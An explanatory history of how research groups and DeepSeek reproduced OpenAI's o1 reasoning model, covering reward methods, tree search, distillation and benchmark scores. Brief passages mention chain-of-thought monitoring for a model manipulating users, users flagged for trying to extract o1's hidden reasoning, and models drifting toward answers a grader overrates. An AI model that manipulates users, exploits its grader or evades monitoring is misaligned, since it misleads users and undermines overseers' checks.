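# How quickly OpenAI's o1 was reproduced: from the September 2024 announcement to DeepSeek-R1

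## What OpenAI revealed about o1 and what it kept secret

OpenAI o1 is a reasoning model, a large language model that works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it gives an answer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with scores in mathematics, programming and science far above those of its earlier models, but did not disclose the training method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores. R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, and DeepSeek also described how it had trained the model.

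What we can infer from those 130 days depends on where OpenAI and its rivals stood at the start. The rivals had the announcement, a few examples of o1's output and several years of published research. OpenAI had started earlier, though outsiders could only roughly estimate when.

### The ideas behind a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. The first stage trains the model only to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and a model that has completed only this stage is called a base model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on mathematics, started from the base version of GPT-4. Post-training is any later training, such as the training on human ratings that turns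 a base model into a usable chatbot.

A base model can fail an arithmetic problem that it solves when asked to think first. In a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo showed an example from GPT-3 in 2021, the year he joined the company to work on reasoning. He had asked it how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighed 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think about the problem first, it wrote that the morning's bags came to 203 kilograms and the afternoon's to 119, then gave the correct total, 322. The model had received no further training between the two answers.

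The intermediate text, including the 203 and the 119, is called a chain of thought. It helps because the model does computation for every token it writes and can read back its own partial results. But the prompting trick only made a right answer more likely, not certain, and GPT-3 could not sustain a useful line of thought for long. There was also little text from which a model could learn to do better because, as Parascandolo pointed out, people seldom write down their inner monologue.

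Reinforcement learning gets round the shortage. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the potato problem. A short program compares each final number with 322 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training then shifts the parameters so that the chains that earned a reward become more probable, and the process repeats over many thousands of problems. No human has to demonstrate the reasoning. In symbols, for a problem $x$ with correct answer $y$, the model samples a chain of thought $r$ and an answer $\hat y$, and training tries to raise the expected reward

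$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\right], \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y, r \mid x)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a chain that ends in 46 contributes nothing to the gradient, while a chain that ends in 322 updates the parameters to make similar chains more likely.

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open post-training methods, introduced the term in November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1. In this kind of training, a verification function replaces the reward model, a second network that developers normally train to predict human ratings. The OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser described two preconditions for the method in OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025). First, someone must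 be able to check the answers, which is possible in mathematics and code but not in most other areas. Second, the starting model must already have some ability to reason, because a model that never reaches a correct answer never receives a reward. A competitor therefore needs a good base model before it can benefit from the method.

Distillation is a cheaper way to get the same behaviour if somebody else has already built a reasoning model. A developer collects that model's written solutions to the potato problem and thousands of others, then trains a second model to reproduce them, without rewards or trial and error. This requires the full solutions, because the second model learns much less from the answer "322" alone than from the working that leads to it.

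Train-time compute is the computation used to train a model, and test-time compute is the computation the model uses to answer a question. Replying "46" takes hardly any test-time compute, and writing out the two multiplications takes more. A model can also use more by sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer, which is called majority voting or consensus. The lecture slides *RL for LLMs* note that voting lifted Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but that the gains flatten out before 100 samples. Noam Brown had built poker programs that played far better when they had time to plan, and he joined OpenAI looking for a general way to give language models the same benefit.

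### The scores of September 2024

OpenAI presented o1 in a web article, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and on the same day released an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini. The highest scores in the article came from the full o1, which outsiders could not yet use. In the talk of early October, Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI still said the company would release it at some point in the future, and it came out in December. Rivals therefore knew the reported scores almost three months before they could test the full model.

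The main evidence was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, single attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), single attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
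| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

These figures come from the article's appendix. The main text gives a different AIME score for GPT-4o, 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, and OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. It matters little next to o1's single-attempt score of 74.4%. The gap between o1's single-attempt and consensus scores matters more, because OpenAI's staff tend to quote the consensus score. El-Kishky gave the AIME results as about 13%, 56–57% and 83%, without mentioning that the last figure used 64 samples, and Kaiser used nearly the same numbers a year later. Comparing a competitor's single-attempt score with 83% makes the competitor look nine points further behind than it was.

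OpenAI also showed that o1 scored higher with more test-time compute. Its AIME result rose to 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers. A version with extra training in programming competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

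Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some ordinary language tasks. This is consistent with a training method that bases rewards on answers that can be checked, although OpenAI did not make that connection.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI stated the central idea in September 2024. It wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training was highly data-efficient. Through that training, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones and to change its approach when one failed. Readers therefore knew that o1 was not just a larger base model or GPT-4o with a clever prompt.

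Probably the most useful technical information OpenAI released was in two plots of o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, one against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the compute spent on answering. In both, accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. Because the gains were steady, a laboratory that saw small improvements in its first experiments now had a reason to keep going. OpenAI did not say how much compute any point represented.

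The article also included o1-preview's complete chains of thought on a handful of problems. In one, the model had to decode a cipher from a single solved example. It counted letters, tried anagrams and simple substitutions, dropped each idea when it failed, and eventually found that averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters in the coded text gave one letter of the message. Researchers who had read about "backtracking" could now see long examples of it in ordinary English.

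Brown and two colleagues added some detail after the launch in a podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. When the team tried simply having the model think for longer, as a baseline, those abilities appeared almost by themselves. Brown called the approach clean and scalable. He also contrasted o1 with the Go program AlphaGo, whose tree search (exploring many possible next moves and pursuing the promising ones) worked for Go but failed for poker. In the October talk, Hongyu Ren said that o1-mini had received a larger share of reasoning data in pretraining and had then gone through the same high-compute reinforcement learning as o1.

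With hindsight these remarks point to a simple method, but they were harder to interpret at the time. Brown never said that o1 did not use search. OpenAI had also used learned scoring functions to reach 93% on AIME and to get its programming results, which suggested that the system might include a second model for grading. OpenAI did not say whether such a model had any role in training.

The list of what the company withheld is longer:

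- the reinforcement learning algorithm
- the reward, including whether it applied to final answers, to single steps or to both
- the training problems and any worked examples used at the start
- the base model
- the amount of compute, for training or for the published scores
- the raw chains of thought that o1 wrote for users

The last item was the most visible to customers. People who used o1-preview in ChatGPT saw a model-written summary of the reasoning, but developers who used OpenAI's programming interface saw less. Willison (2024) observed on launch day, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that OpenAI charged developers for the hidden reasoning tokens without showing them, and that it suggested allowing around 25,000 of these tokens for a suitable problem.

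OpenAI explained why it hid o1's chain of thought. It said the chain might let the company monitor a model, for instance for signs that it was manipulating a user. This required leaving the chain unaltered, so OpenAI could not train it to follow content policies, and it did not want to show customers text without that training. The company said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to distil o1 by training their models on its reasoning. When the podcast's hosts asked Brown whether the decision had been contentious, he said no and compared it to keeping a frontier model's weights private.

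The monitoring and commercial arguments support the same policy, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI enforced the policy. Futurism, citing Ars Technica, described emails in which the company told users that it had flagged their requests as attempts to get around its safeguards, and that they could lose access to the model if they committed further violations.

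Hiding the chains of thought blocked the easiest form of copying, but competitors could still generate chains with their own models and check the answers. Willison expected other labs, including developers of open-weight models, to start replicating some of the results.

### Research that already pointed this way

A rival trying to reproduce o1 could start with the published literature. *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), had described a training loop that needs little more than a language model and a set of problems with known answers. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a chain of thought for every problem. The researchers keep the chains that end in the right answer, train the original model on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. For problems the model cannot solve, they give it the answer as a hint, ask for reasoning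 that leads there, and add that reasoning to the training data without the hint.

Zelikman and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, its accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version that had learned from answers without reasoning. On a test of everyday common sense, it scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times its size. They also wrote down the policy gradient given earlier and pointed out that discarding wrong chains is the same as multiplying them by a reward of zero, so their loop already approximated reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Two months before o1's launch, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's secret project resembled STaR (*Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*, 2024).

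OpenAI's own publications instead focused on training models to check solutions. According to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, the company had earlier trained a "verifier" to judge whether a solution to a grade-school problem was correct, and found that a small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger on its own. Lightman and colleagues then asked whether a verifier should grade the final answer or every step. A solution to the potato problem might contain 17 × 7 = 129 and then 203 + 129 = 322. The two mistakes cancel out, so a check of the final answer would accept the solution, but a process reward model, which grades each step, should mark the first step as wrong.

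To train such a grader, OpenAI paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and it released the labels. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 test problems and let the grader choose one. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time. A final-answer grader chose correct solutions less often, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew.

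All this concerned the grader, while the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed. Lightman and colleagues called improving that model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" that they had deliberately left aside. OpenAI's official credits for o1 list Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, who all worked on the 2023 paper, among the foundational contributors. An outsider who connected the two projects had good reason to suspect that step-by-step grading was the secret behind o1.

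By February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek had a working reinforcement learning system for mathematics and people who had run it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, teaching it to follow instructions, and then applying reinforcement learning with a new algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek later used for R1. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, and on a set of grade-school problems from 82.9% to 88.2%. The paper also compared grading by outcome with grading by step.

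Open research continued in the same direction, apparently without anyone fully seeing where it would lead. *Tulu 3* appeared two months after o1 and used verifiable rewards in a small final training stage, on roughly 10,000 prompts, to improve a general chatbot's mathematics and its ability to follow precise instructions. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that researchers now regard that stage as a precursor of reasoning models such as R1.

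The ingredients were public, but no published work had shown that they could do much more than add a few points. A five-point gain on MATH is respectable for a small model, though it gives no reason to expect a jump from 9.3% to 74.4% on a harder test. OpenAI had evidence that the curve kept rising, which it published in September 2024.

### When the work began inside OpenAI

The 130 days are counted from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had the method for some time before then, so its lead is longer if counted from the discovery. The discovery date is the relevant one for measuring how long a secret lasts, but it is much less certain.

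The longest account comes from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. McGrew dates the first experiments with test-time compute to about 2020, when GPT-3 was new, and says that OpenAI really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. Parascandolo's potato problem is from that year. Kaiser also recalled that the team had worked on o1 for a few years before the release. He said one early motive was a plot of results on grade-school problems from the time between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Models had reached about 35%, and the trend implied that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters and more text than the internet holds.

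Brown said that much of the research in those years failed and that OpenAI's leadership kept funding it. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at the company trying to improve its models at mathematics, using various purpose-built systems, and was less sure than Brown that the new direction would work. One training run convinced him. The model scored higher on mathematics than any of the earlier systems, and its chains of thought showed a new behavior. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and reconsidered its approach. The run is the closest thing on record to a moment of discovery, but Lightman did not say when it took place.

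Press reports suggest that OpenAI had made an advance by November 2023. That month, days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to the report, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students when given vast computing resources. Reuters could not verify the claim, but a source said that the results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters also reported that staff had warned the board about the discovery in a letter, though The Decoder noted that a source of The Verge denied that the board had ever received one. Altman's own remarks are better established. The day before his dismissal, he told an audience in San Francisco that he had been in the room for four great advances at OpenAI, the latest "just in the last couple of weeks". He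 did not mention Q*, but *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) suggested that he may have meant it.

The link from Q* to o1 is better established than the drama around Q*. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI's Strawberry project was formerly called Q*. Two sources said they had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which it answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could. One source described it as a special form of post-training and said that how it worked was kept secret even within OpenAI. The Information also reported that Strawberry had been Q*, and that OpenAI hoped to launch it in the autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* describes Jerry Tworek's work on the approach as it went from Q* to Strawberry to o1. OpenAI credits Tworek, who has since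 left the company, as the overall leader of its reasoning research.

If OpenAI knew by November 2023 that it had a promising approach, it was about fourteen months ahead of R1's release, rather than the four months that separated o1's announcement from R1. Counting from 2021 gives more than three years, but that includes time spent on failed ideas, which a follower could skip. McGrew said that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "in a few months". But DeepSeek's work also began before September 2024. Shao and colleagues published GRPO only about three months after the first reports of Q*, when OpenAI had not yet said anything in public about how it trained a model to reason.

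## Researchers who guessed at search and step-by-step grading

Most of the groups that tried to reproduce o1 in the autumn of 2024 started with systems modelled on AlphaGo rather than with reinforcement learning on final answers. In these systems, one language model proposes steps, a second grades them and a search procedure decides which steps to pursue. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described most of the efforts up to November this way and presented a system of the same kind. The design was a sensible inference from what OpenAI had published, although it had more parts than R1 needed.

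### Four readings of OpenAI's announcement

Tree search could explain both o1's changes of approach and its gains from more test-time compute, since a search abandons bad branches and usually finds better answers the longer it runs. After studying o1's published chains of thought, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) that the model's reflection and backtracking resembled a search through a tree of reasoning steps.

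Researchers who guessed that o1 used a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution, relied mostly on OpenAI's 2023 paper on step-by-step grading and on the learned scoring function behind o1's best AIME result. Such a grader could guide a search while o1 answered, or it could supply rewards only during training.

Other researchers suspected that o1 had simply imitated long worked solutions, including their mistakes and corrections. Qin and colleagues counted the words in OpenAI's eight sample chains. The chain for a mathematics problem was 18,751 tokens long and contained "Wait" 14 times, while the chain for a safety question had only 510 tokens. OpenAI had also called its training highly data-efficient, which would make sense if a few thousand good examples were enough to teach this style of writing.

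Plain reinforcement learning on final answers was the most literal reading of OpenAI's description of o1's training. It also fitted the fact that o1 improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. On 21 November, Hu (2024), who kept a popular list of papers on reproducing o1, suggested a pipeline along these lines, with continued pretraining, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

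Published results, such as DeepSeek's five-point gain on MATH, gave little support to the literal reading. o1's sample chains of thought were also continuous text, in which the model dropped an idea by saying so, and this was evidence against search. But it didn't rule search out, because OpenAI could have used a search program to write the examples o1 learned from.

### How tree search works on a mathematics problem

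Take the potato problem again, with 29 morning bags and 17 afternoon bags of 7 kilograms each. The problem forms the root of a tree, and each node below it adds one step to a solution. Suppose the model has proposed three first steps:

- A: the morning's bags weigh 29 × 7 = 203 kilograms
- B: the shop sold 29 + 17 = 46 bags
- C: the morning's bags weigh 29 × 7 = 193 kilograms, which is wrong

The search program has visited A six times, with an average score of 0.8 from the grader. It has visited B and C once each, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. In the usual procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, the program continues from the step $s_j$ with the highest value of

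$$V(s_j) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s_j)}}.$$

Here $V(s_j)$ is the step's average score, $N(s_j)$ is its number of visits, $N(s)$ is its parent's number of visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the program favours less-visited steps. With $c=1$ and eight visits to the parent, the formula gives 1.35 for A, 1.62 for B and 1.12 for C. Although A has the higher average score, the program picks B because it has hardly explored that step.

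The model now writes three continuations of B. Two of them calculate 46 × 7 = 322, and the third repeats GPT-3's mistake and answers 46 kilograms. The grader scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the program passes these scores back up the tree. B's average becomes (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65, and its visit count rises to four. The program repeats this cycle until it reaches a fixed limit, then returns its best complete solution.

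A process reward model can score each step as soon as it appears. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a grader on finished solutions, because step labels would have taken too much computation to produce. To judge an unfinished solution, their program had the model complete it several times, graded the completed versions and averaged the scores. The extra completions made every search slower.

Without a grader, the tree soon becomes unmanageable. Qin and colleagues gave the example of a tree with three continuations per step and ten levels, which has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps in the last level alone. If the program keeps only the three steps the grader scores highest at each level, it generates no more than 90 steps in total. But if the grader scores the only correct path too low, the program discards it for good.

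### Why words are harder to search than Go

A Go program chooses among at most 361 points, and the rules determine who has won, but a language model can phrase its next step in practically endless ways, and no rule defines where a step ends. In *Marco-o1*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba's international commerce division tried searching over whole steps, 64-token pieces and 32-token pieces, but could not tell which was best. They considered searching over single tokens impractical because of the computation required and the difficulty of designing a grader for such small units.

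Good step labels were also hard to obtain. Few university groups could afford human labels on OpenAI's scale. A cheaper method is to have the model complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is right. These counts are noisy, since a wrong step can lead to the right answer by luck and a good step can score badly if the model makes a mistake later. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research Asia, noted that even human experts struggle to score steps consistently, for instance when several are correct and they must decide which is best.

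The grader is also a language model with weaknesses, and a search tends to find solutions that the grader overrates. Jiang and colleagues' experiments seem to show a mild case of this. When an early grader chose among five solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 65.6% of the time, but only 63.8% of the time when it had 40 to choose from. The difference is nine problems out of 500, so it could be chance. Still, more candidates ought to help, and after extra training in mathematics the grader improved over the same range, from 65.2% to 66.6%.

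The risk is greater during training, because the model's parameters shift towards whatever the grader rewards, including convincing mistakes. A program that compares a final number with 322 is much harder to fool. DeepSeek also tried tree search and process reward models while developing R1, but abandoned both.

### Using search to write training examples

Qin and colleagues' first report covered their work up to 8 October, less than four weeks after OpenAI's announcement. They said they wanted to document their attempts, including the failures, so that others could avoid repeating them, and that they were not aiming to match o1. They considered four ways to produce long chains of thought: tree search, a loop in which the model proposes and criticizes its own steps, a debate between two models, and written records of people solving problems.

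Their main experiment used search to generate examples for a model to imitate. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B, the base model DeepSeek had released in February, to write solutions in numbered lines, then used it to build the search trees. At first, Math-Shepherd, a public process reward model, graded the steps, but it did poorly on difficult problems. The team replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini, which had scored 0.855 on a test of step grading, compared with 0.734 for Math-Shepherd.

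To turn a tree into a chain of thought, a program followed the path to the correct answer but occasionally took a wrong branch. After each wrong branch, it added the grader's explanation of the mistake and returned to the correct path. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to read smoothly. The team produced 327 such chains and called training on them "journey learning".

On 500 MATH problems, the model scored 47.0% after learning from these chains, compared with 38.6% after learning from 327 direct solutions taken from the same trees. A second starting version showed a similar gain, from 34.8% to 42.8%. Qin and colleagues believed they had worked out the most important component of o1.

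The comparison suggests that long solutions with corrections teach more than short ones, but it can't show why. The long chains also contained explanations from o1-mini and rewriting by GPT-4o, both much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. In February, reinforcement learning had already taken DeepSeek's model from the same base to 51.7% on the full MATH test. The two test sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the new result gave no evidence that search was the better method. In a second paper, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the group described distillation as a cost-effective and reliable way to get the data.

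### Using search to answer questions

Other groups ran the search each time their system answered a question. *OpenR* (2024), a free software framework for reproducing o1's reasoning, came out in October. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a December survey of ways to reproduce o1, likened OpenR's design to AlphaGo's. The survey grouped OpenR with the system of Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Renmin University of China.

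The Renmin team used Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write solutions and to grade them. They first trained it on about 10,000 solutions from a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, to teach it the step format. They then measured the effect of each addition.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2% | 17.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 58.3% | 19.2% |
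| Best of 100 solutions, chosen by the grader | 69.0% | 30.3% |
| Tree search | 70.8% | 34.3% |

Most of the gain on MATH came from fine-tuning and from choosing among many complete solutions. Tree search added another 1.8 points, and 4.0 points on the harder OlympiadBench. Changing the model behind the grader mattered more. When the team built the grader on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-focused model of similar size, its accuracy in choosing among 20 solutions rose from 62.4% to 71.2%. Jiang and colleagues admitted at the end of their report that they were still looking for the "real" way to reproduce o1.

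Marco-o1, the Alibaba system, did without a trained grader. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 60,266 examples, of which 10,000 came from their own tree search and 45,125 from a public collection of o1-style reasoning. During a search, the program scored each path by the model's confidence. For every token, it divided the probability of the chosen token by the combined probability of the five likeliest, and it averaged the results over the path:

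$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_{i,k}}.$$

Using the model's own confidence as the score takes almost no extra compute, but a model that writes "46 kilograms" with high confidence gets a high score even if the answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues reported "significant randomness" in the search results and planned to train a proper grader.

They tested Marco-o1 on grade-school mathematics. On the English questions, accuracy rose from 84.0% for the original model to 85.6% after fine-tuning, then to 90.4% with search over whole steps. (The paper's text gives the total gain as 6.17 points, but its table implies 6.4.) On the Chinese questions, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 71.2%, perhaps because the examples were in English, and the best search raised it to 82.4%. Search clearly helped, but these problems were far easier than those on AIME. The original model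 already got 96.0% of the English questions right at least once in 32 attempts, so the search mainly had to pick out answers the model could already produce.

Zhao and colleagues hoped to extend o1-style reasoning to open-ended tasks with Marco-o1. They showed some good translations of slang but reported no scores for them, and they acknowledged that the model fell short of o1.

### The case that search worked

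The best evidence for search came from Microsoft in early January 2025, shortly before DeepSeek released R1. Guan and colleagues' system, rStar-Math, addressed bad step labels. The model wrote every step both in words and as Python code, and the program discarded any step whose code failed to run. This removed some errors, although code can run and still calculate the wrong thing.

The team also asked less of its grader. The search produced a score for each step according to how often it led to a correct answer, but Guan and colleagues did not trust the exact values. They took the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring candidates at each point and trained the grader only to rank the good ones above the bad. For one such pair, training minimized

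$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}),$$

where $r$ is the grader's score and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the good step's score pulls ahead, so the grader never has to learn whether a step deserves 0.7 or 0.8.

Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 problems with known answers and ran four rounds of training. In each round, they used search to generate solutions, then trained a new model and a new grader on the best ones. From the second round on, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model generated the solutions. As the models improved, they solved harder problems, which the researchers then added to the training data.

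| Round | Olympiad-level training problems solved | AIME 2024, model alone | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | – | 0.0% | – |
| 1 | 21.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The search scores in the table come from 16 candidate solutions per problem. With 64, the final system reached 53.3% on AIME and 90.0% on MATH. Small models had never done so well. Some of the improvement remained without search at answer time, as the model alone went from solving none of the 30 AIME problems to solving eight. When the team instead sampled solutions, filtered them only with a final-answer grader, and fine-tuned the same base model on them, the model solved four.

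Guan and colleagues were too generous in saying that their models rivalled o1. Their 53.3% is above o1-preview's single-attempt score of 44.6%, but o1-preview reached 56.7% when it too had 64 samples, and the full o1 reached 83.3%. They also wrote that they had not distilled a superior model, but their small model did have help at the start. A 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced the solutions for the first round, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. Neither was a reasoning model, so Guan and colleagues had not copied o1's method.

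The method required substantial computation for a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round of data generation took about two weeks on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The next two rounds took three days each on 60 older A100 chips, and the last took a week. Each candidate solution to an AIME problem required 15,693 generated tokens on average, so 64 candidates took about a million tokens per problem. The longest of OpenAI's sample chains had fewer than 19,000 tokens. On AIME and MATH, accuracy had nearly stopped rising by 64 candidates.

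rStar-Math shows that a careful search can get a great deal out of a small model in a subject where answers and calculations are easy to check. Guan and colleagues expected the method to extend to programming and general reasoning but did not test this.

### What secrecy cost these groups

The Renmin team changed direction between November and December. In *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2024) explained that their earlier grader did not work well outside mathematics and that tree search was too slow for practical use. They had also failed to reproduce the steady improvement OpenAI got from more train-time compute. They now suspected that o1 wrote its reasoning and answer in a single pass, with no search program or elaborate grader.

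DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba's QwQ, both released in November, had helped change their minds. Unlike o1, these models showed their chains of thought in full. The Renmin team collected 3,900 of these chains and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate them. Its AIME score rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, and its MATH score from 80.0% to 90.2%.

Only part of the almost 20-point gap between that 90.2% and the old system's best score, 70.8% with tree search, can be due to the wrong guess. About half of it came from a larger and better base model, which scored 80.0% before any of this training. The fine-tuning data also came from somebody else's reasoning models.

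The time lost to the wrong guess was modest. The Renmin team would have lost at most about three months, even if it had worked on search every day since OpenAI's announcement. Secrecy was also not the only reason groups pursued search, since three of the eight people behind rStar-Math had already worked on *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), which applied tree search to small models in August, before o1 was announced. OpenAI's silence gave such groups no reason to stop. If o1 needed neither tree search nor a step grader, OpenAI could have saved them much of the work by saying so.

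These groups were also short of computing power. Min and colleagues named reinforcement learning as a promising next step but put it off because they lacked the compute. Guan and colleagues ran all four rounds on only one base model for the same reason, and they thanked colleagues who had lent them GPU time. With a full recipe, both groups could have tried the right experiment on a small model in September, but to match o1 they would also have needed a much stronger base model and the compute to train it.

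DeepSeek had an advantage in both respects. It had been running reinforcement learning on mathematics since at least February, and by the end of December it had DeepSeek-V3, a general model that scored 39.2% on AIME before DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model.

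## How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek made R1 by applying a reinforcement learning algorithm it had published in February 2024 to a much stronger base model it released that December. For mathematics and programming, simple programs checked the final answers. This approach was the most literal interpretation of OpenAI's announcement, and DeepSeek chose it after early trials of tree search and step-by-step grading.

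### The eleven months before R1

Shao and colleagues introduced the algorithm, GRPO, in an experiment that was small compared with R1's training. They trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampled 64 answers to each, and capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. The cap prevented DeepSeek's model from reasoning at the length of the mathematics chain of thought that OpenAI later published, which ran to more than 18,000 tokens.

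The team also found that training improved the results of majority voting but did not raise the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. Shao and colleagues inferred that training had made correct answers more likely without improving the model's underlying abilities. To get better results, they proposed sampling answers with tree search and building better step graders, ideas that other groups took up after OpenAI announced o1.

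DeepSeek showed its first reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model performed at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, and promised open models soon. It also published a plot showing that the AIME score rose steadily with the length of the model's reasoning, much like OpenAI's plot of test-time compute. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek reported 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% on MATH against 85.5%. But the model led on only three of six reasoning tests, and its AIME score was well below the full o1's.

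DeepSeek had a working reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, within ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that this model had fewer parameters than R1, so DeepSeek probably spent much of the next two months moving to a larger base model.

That larger model was DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that came out in December. Most of its parameters belong to small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated that these experts hold about 653 billion parameters, but V3 uses only 37 billion in total for any one token. Its attention mechanism also stores less information about earlier text than the usual design does, but requires more arithmetic. Both features probably helped with reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write many long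 answers.

DeepSeek started R1's training from V3-Base, the V3 model as it stood after pretraining. V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The 39.2% score on AIME is for the finished V3 chatbot, which had gone through further training.

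On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company also released R1-Zero, an experimental model that had learned to reason without worked examples, and six smaller models distilled from R1. The paper explained the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages, but left out many details needed to repeat the work.

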